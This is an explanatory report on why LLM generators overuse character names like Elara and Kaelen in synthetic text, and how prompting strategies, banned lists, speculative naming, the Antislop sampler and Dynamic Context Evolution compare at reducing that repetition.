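Every list favours some names over others. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, for example, describes name dictionaries with 136,000 first names and 338,000 surnames from the voter files of six Southern US states. Researchers use them to estimate race from names. A developer who used them to name characters would get the names of registered voters in one region. The lists in *Whose Facts Win?* are narrower because they leave out every name below the top 200.

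The way a program draws from the list also matters. If every name is equally likely, the result is as varied as possible, but a name that a dozen people have will appear as often as "James". Favoring common names is more realistic but leads to more repetition. Kim and colleagues may have drawn the names in Privasis evenly. They took all the first names from US records, yet 95% of the resulting people weren't American, which would be surprising if the most common American names had dominated. They attribute the mix of nationalities to the diversity of the US population. The most common ethnicity was South Asian, while East Asian and Latin American people were under-represented.

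A random name may not fit the character. One document in Privasis concerns Tanah Kuznetsova, a Russian woman born in 1944. Her first name is unusual in Russia, though her surname is ordinary. The program presumably drew "Tanah" from the US records, and the language model built a Russian identity around it. Her colleague in the same document has a much more typical name, Natalia Petrova, probably because the language model chose it itself. Choosing the nationality first and then drawing a first name from a list for that country would avoid most such mismatches.

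A random name may also belong to a real person, and a corpus of false facts could then attribute an invented claim to a real doctor. *Whose Facts Win?* excluded any name with an English Wikipedia page, which protects only well-known people. Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web for 100 of their invented people. At least eight shared their exact name with someone real, but the other details didn't match. Letting the generator choose names doesn't remove this risk, since many real people are named Elena Rodriguez.

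## Eight ways of telling a generator to vary its names

A developer who doesn't supply names can still try to influence which ones the generator picks. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared eight ways of doing this, from a plain request to a program that counts every name a model has used. They collected 44,782 short stories in English, Spanish, French and German.

The generators were 10 models in different configurations, which the paper counts as 20 models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, for example, counts as four because it was run with text or picture input, each with and without reasoning. None was a Claude model. Every story had to include five pictograms in a fixed order, which the model received as either an image or a list of words. Each configuration wrote about 200 stories under each strategy.

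### The Slop Ratio

The main measure is the Slop Ratio, the probability that two characters drawn at random from a collection share a name. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of the $N$ characters, it is

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose a collection has ten characters, four with the same name and six with names of their own. The shared name contributes 4 × 3 = 12 and the others contribute nothing, so the ratio is 12/90, or 0.13. The collision probability for the same characters is 0.22, because it also counts each character as a match with itself. In a large collection the two measures are almost equal.

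The Slop Ratio needs no list of suspect names, so unlike a count against a fixed list, it can detect displacement, the growth of new repeated names after a ban on the old ones. Suppose the shared name in the example is Elara, and a developer bans it. If the model then calls those four characters Hemlock, the count of Elaras falls from four to zero, but the Slop Ratio stays at 0.13.

To measure displacement, Mozo Quesada and colleagues split the ratio into two parts that add up to it. The known part comes from names that made up at least 2% of a model's characters under the plain request, and the emergent part comes from all other names. The emergent part is small under the plain request by definition, because any name common there counts as known.

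### The strategies and their results

The eight strategies are:

- **Plain request.** The prompt contains no instruction about names.
- **Request to avoid clichés.** The prompt asks for names that aren't clichéd.
- **Banned names.** The prompt lists the 20 names that the model used most under the plain request and forbids them.
- **Second pass.** The model writes the story with placeholders such as "CHAR_1", then chooses the names in a second call.
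- **Reviewer.** A reviewing agent looks up the story's names in a database and asks for a rewrite if the model has used one more than three times, or if it appears in more than 1% of all stories. It can ask for up to three rewrites.
- **Speculative naming, in three versions.** The model writes the story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, and a program picks one set. The versions differ in how heavily the program penalises names the model has used before.

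Llama 3.3 70B rarely named its characters when given the plain request, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues left it out of most averages. The average Slop Ratio for the plain request is 0.073 without it and 0.070 with it. The table covers all 20 configurations, and its third column gives the share of characters in the English stories whose first name appears in US Social Security records.

| Strategy | Change in Slop Ratio | Names on US records | Tokens (plain request = 1) |
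|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 52.2% | 1 |
| Request to avoid clichés | +0.011 | 45.6% | not reported |
| Banned names | −0.051 | 20.2% | 1.34 |
| Second pass | −0.043 | 39.1% | 2.99 |
| Reviewer | −0.060 | 37.7% | 2.76 |
| Speculative, no penalty | −0.062 | 42.7% | about 3.3 |
| Speculative, moderate penalty | −0.065 | 44.0% | 3.28 |
| Speculative, strict | −0.067 | 43.7% | 3.30 |

Asking for names that aren't clichéd didn't help. The Slop Ratio rose in 13 of the 20 configurations, although the average increase could be due to chance. A model has no record of its earlier stories, so a general warning doesn't show which names it overuses.

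Even warning a model about a specific bias may not correct it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options at stated frequencies, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. In 200 separate calls, it always chose A. Across five such tasks, a prompt that pointed out the bias did no better than the plain instruction.

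### What a ban displaces

Banning 20 names cut the known part of the Slop Ratio from 0.070 to 0.002, but the emergent part rose from 0.002 to 0.014, the highest of any strategy. Google's Gemma 3 27B went from naming 68 characters Tiber under the plain request to naming 44 Hemlock under the ban. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B went from 30 characters named Elias to 42 named Veyra.

In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' results, banned lists removed most of the repetition and moved some of it to other names. They conclude, more strongly, that the lists only move it. The known part fell by 0.068 and the emergent part rose by 0.012, so a little under a fifth of the repetition came back under new names. The total fell by more than three-quarters, from a level equivalent to about 14 equally common names to one equivalent to about 60. Even Ministral, with its 42 Veyras, had roughly half its former Slop Ratio.

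Jang and colleagues found the same partial displacement with numbers. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls.

The ban did make matters worse for Llama 3.3 70B. Under the plain request, only 12% of its stories contained a proper name. When the prompt listed forbidden names, the model named characters more often, calling 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. This raised its Slop Ratio from 0.028 to 0.081. The list may have suggested that the story needed names.

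Some models also seem to have ignored the ban. Under the plain request, one Qwen model named 10 characters Barnaby. That made it the model's third most common name, so it should have been on the model's list of banned names. Under the ban, the model named 25 characters Barnaby.

A more serious problem is that the new names were often not real. The share found in US records fell from 52% to 20%, and the equivalent share in German from 43% to 9%. An invented name like Zorvath may suit a fairy tale, but not a realistic text about, for example, a Food and Drug Administration committee.

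A list also has to match the language. When the top 50 names in one language were combined with the top 50 in another, on average fewer than one in ten of the names appeared in both top 50s. Gemma used Tiber 67 times in English and never in Spanish or French.

### Asking for several answers at once

Speculative naming without a penalty reduced the Slop Ratio by 89%, from 0.073 to 0.008, much more than the second pass did. Both strategies use placeholders and a second call, but speculative naming uses that call to get five sets of names instead of one, with a probability for each set, and then picks a set at random according to those probabilities.

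Verbalized sampling is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their theory of typicality bias. In the standard version, the user asks for five responses, each with a probability. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 10%. They argue that a model gives its most typical answer to any request, so it writes much the same story each time it is asked for one, but gives a varied set when asked for a distribution. They print three stories that a model wrote in response to the same ordinary prompt, and all three begin "Without a goodbye, Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold".

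Jang and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They measured the distance between a model's answers and a target distribution as the amount of probability that would have to move to make them match. For example, always choosing A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives a distance of 0.30. Over their five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution in a single call. But the prompt stated the target, so the model only had to repeat it. Their test on 100 opinion-poll questions is more informative because the model had to estimate the public's answers. Its description was 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for separate answers from 100 simulated people.

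The probabilities may matter less than the list, because a model with its earlier sets in context is unlikely to repeat them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers in one list. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain list covered 93% of the possible answers and the list with probabilities covered 87%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

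Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit in the experiment here that most resembles making a training corpus. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 competition maths questions, had a Qwen model solve them, and finetuned three smaller models on the results. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests.

| How the generator received the request | Accuracy after finetuning |
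|---|---|
| One question per call | 30.6% |
| Five questions per call | 34.3% |
| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, then five more in the same conversation, and so on | 37.5% |
| No finetuning | 32.8% |

Finetuning on questions generated in separate requests made the models worse on average, while finetuning on questions from any method that requested several at once made them better. Most of the gain over separate requests came from asking for a list, and also asking for probabilities added about two points. The questions differ in their mathematics as well as their wording, so the result doesn't show that varying names alone would help.

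Verbalized sampling still has no memory between calls. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues used speculative naming without a penalty on Qwen 3.5 9B, Elara remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9 to 12% of characters.

### Speculative naming step by step

The other two versions add a memory. The method takes its name from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. Here the model drafts names and a simple program checks how often it has used them:

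1. The model writes the story with placeholders for the characters.
2. It proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability, $\hat{p}_i$.
3. The program looks up each name's share of characters in two places: the model's stories under the plain request, and the current run so far. The larger share is the name's score. The count for the current run takes effect only after 50 characters.
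4. It adds up the scores in each set to get $s_i$.
5. It picks one set at random, with probabilities proportional to $\hat{p}_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
6. It puts the chosen names into the story and adds them to the count.

Suppose the program is choosing between two sets. The first has a stated probability of 0.5 and includes a name with a score of 0.18, roughly Elara's share in the English stories. The second has a stated probability of 0.2 and contains only new names. With $\lambda$ at 0, the program picks the first set 71% of the time. With $\lambda$ at 10, the moderate penalty, the first set's weight falls to 0.5 × $e^{-1.8}$, or about 0.08, and the program picks it 29% of the time.

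The moderate penalty has much less effect on a name that is only starting to spread. A name with a 5% share keeps 61% of its weight, which helps explain why Kaelen became the most common name in several models' stories at this setting.

The strict version replaces the penalty with a cutoff. It rejects any set containing a name with a score of 2% or more, then picks the most probable remaining set. If none remains, it picks the set with the lowest total score. This reduced the known part of the Slop Ratio to zero and the emergent part to 0.0036, lowering the total by 95%. The most common name accounted for 2.6% of characters on average, compared with 21% under the plain request.

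Surnames make this result look better than it is. The Slop Ratio counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, and about 40% of names from speculative naming include a surname, compared with 3 to 5% under the plain request. Under the strict version, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's three most common names were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which together accounted for 21 fictional characters.

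When Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted only first names, the strict version's Slop Ratio rose to 0.0100, barely lower than the reviewer's 0.0108. The plain request's ratio can't change much on this count because few of its names include surnames, so the reduction on first names is probably about 86% rather than 95%.

In its description of the method, the paper states that the program scored first names, but in its list of limitations it states that the program scored full names. Scoring by full name better explains the three Kaelens, since a 2% cutoff on first names should have stopped most of them. Scoring first names and surnames separately would catch a first name that recurs with different surnames. This matters for expert names too, since the Elenas in Voss's lists also had many different surnames.

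### Antislop: blocking names inside the model

All these strategies work through prompts, so a developer can use them with any commercial model. Access to the model's probabilities or weights allows more direct control. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) first compares a model's stories with human writing to find the words and phrases the model overuses. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often in Gemma 3 12B's stories as in human text.

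Their sampler then checks for these phrases as the model writes. When a whole phrase has appeared, the sampler goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. Banning the first token outright would block other words too. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" and "atonic", for example, the ban would also block "cat". At lower strengths, the sampler lets a phrase through if the model has no plausible alternative, so a story about tapestries can still mention them.

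The sampler can suppress every phrase on a list, but repeated backtracking reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore also use the sampler to produce training data. Each time it backtracks, it records the rejected token and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

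Finetuning on these records raises the alternatives' logits relative to the rejected one. If $\Delta_c$ is the amount by which alternative $c$'s logit exceeds the rejected token's, the training minimises a weighted average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)$$

The weight of each alternative shrinks to zero as $\Delta_c$ approaches the margin $m$, which is 2 by default. Training therefore stops favoring an alternative once it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token. If all four alternatives reached that point, Elara would have about a 3% chance among the five names. Additional penalties keep the rest of the vocabulary close to its original logits. Disabling the margin reduced the model's writing score from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100.

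The finetuned Gemma used the 2,000 banned words and phrases 92% less often, and its writing score stayed about the same. The reduction was 89% for a Mistral model but only 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, which Paech and colleagues had to train more cautiously. Ordinary DPO on the same data reduced Gemma's use of the banned words and phrases by about 82% and lowered its writing score by five points.

These percentages count only phrases on the list, so they can't show displacement. Paech and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their software can run extra rounds to find phrases that emerge after the first ban. But in their published configuration for the 2,000-phrase list, the later rounds add no phrases.

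Mozo Quesada and colleagues provide the missing measurement for a larger Gemma model finetuned in this way. Under the plain request, its Slop Ratio was 0.044, compared with 0.091 for ordinary Gemma. They cite the model as another case of displacement, and a new name, Flora, did reach its top three. But Tiber was still the most common name, falling only from 68 characters to 47, so most of the remaining repetition came from an old name that the finetuning had failed to suppress. Tiber may not have been on the list, because Paech and colleagues build their lists from stories written to Reddit prompts, which would probably miss a name that a generator uses mainly for scientists.

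### Dynamic Context Evolution: a memory for ideas

Lingo and Chhajer propose Dynamic Context Evolution, which keeps a record of ideas instead of the names that speculative naming records. The model rates how likely another model would be to produce each idea, and the software discards those rated 10% or higher. The software then rejects any remaining idea whose similarity in meaning to an accepted idea is above 0.85. Finally, it rewrites the prompt for every batch to show ten recent ideas, five ideas from overcrowded areas, and a count of ideas by category. Each prompt also includes one of four instructions, such as to imagine how someone from another industry would approach the problem.

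With this method, the share of near-duplicates among the later exam questions fell from 34% to zero. This is expected, because the filter removes pairs with a similarity above 0.85, which is how the measure defines near-duplicates. Lingo and Chhajer repeated the measurement for packaging ideas, using a different model to compare meanings, and again found no near-duplicates. With that model, however, the share was only 0.8% even without the method.

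The rewritten prompts are better evidence that memory helps, because they changed what the model wrote. The filter rejected 30% of Claude Haiku 4.5's packaging ideas as near-duplicates without the rewritten prompts, and 11% with them.

The self-ratings look less useful. Of 1,000 ordinary packaging ideas, the model rated 852 as too predictable, but 826 of those weren't near-duplicates of anything. The ratings also barely correlated with how typical an idea was of the collection. This is another reason to doubt that the probabilities in verbalized sampling account for much of its effect.

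Lingo and Chhajer also trained small classifiers to predict the category of each idea. For packaging, the score rose from 15.2% to 30.5%. For exam questions with a fixed number of categories, it fell from 83.8% to 12.7%, largely because filtering left only 54 training examples, compared with 355. The comparison may also favour repetitive data, because they tested each classifier on held-out examples from its own dataset, where near-duplicates of the training examples make the test easier.

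Dynamic Context Evolution wouldn't have prevented the generator from reusing the name Dr. Elena Rodriguez, because its filter compares documents by meaning. A memo on Relyvrio and a report on Roman concrete have such different meanings that both would pass even if they named the same expert. Two memos on Relyvrio would look similar whether or not their experts had the same name. The method would need to record names in its memory to control them.

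The same approach works for other details. *Lost in the Request* (2026) describes a dataset of rewritten requests for testing email agents, in which many rewrites started with the same phrase. The generator now produces six candidates at a time, and a program keeps the one whose opening words have been least common so far.

### Applying the results to training corpora

Mozo Quesada and colleagues didn't train any models on their stories, and a strategy could help much more or much less with synthetic training documents, such as ones about drug approval, than it did with these stories. Picture prompts encourage fantasy, where a model can invent a name like Kaelen more freely than in a memo. The form of the prompt also had a large effect. Under the plain request, Qwen 3.5 9B's Slop Ratio was 0.135 when the model received the pictograms as words and 0.014 when it received them as an image.

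Each configuration also ran only once per strategy, so the smaller differences, such as the one between the moderate and strict versions, might not recur in a second run. The large differences, such as the one between the plain request and speculative naming, are unlikely to be due to chance because they appear in nearly every configuration.

The strict version has an advantage on the Slop Ratio, which counts common names, because it rejects names that are already common. Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge this for the known part and put more weight on the emergent part. But the program also counts names during the run, so it directly reduces the emergent part too.

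That makes independent checks more important. The names on official records give moderate support, since the strict version's share in English was 44%, compared with 52% for the plain request and 20% for the ban. Human judgements add little. Three readers, including the study's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced them. When the strict version was compared with the plain request, a majority had a preference in eight pairs and found the strict version's names more natural in six, which could easily happen by chance. The strict version and the reviewer tied at four pairs each.

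The 2% cutoff would also need changing for a large corpus. In a run of 200 stories with two characters each, it allows a name about eight uses. In 40,000 documents with one invented expert each, it would allow 800. Fifty names could fill the whole corpus without exceeding the cutoff by much, for a Slop Ratio of about 0.02. That is far better than one name appearing in 22,400 documents, but a limit on the number of uses would be safer than a limit on the share. The count should also continue from one corpus to the next. Otherwise, the same few names could spread across subjects again in each new corpus.

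If speculative naming multiplied the $80 cost of a 40,000-document corpus by 3.3, the total would be about $264, which is manageable. Developers who send many requests in parallel would need those requests to share one count, but a short delay in updating it would make little difference.

Placeholders could reduce the cost further by avoiding a second call to the model. The model would mark every incidental person in a document with a placeholder, and a program would then fill the placeholders from an outside list. This would also work without knowing in advance how many people a document will mention. The model would need to record each person's sex and likely origin alongside the placeholder so the program could choose a fitting name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues didn't test combining placeholders with an outside list.
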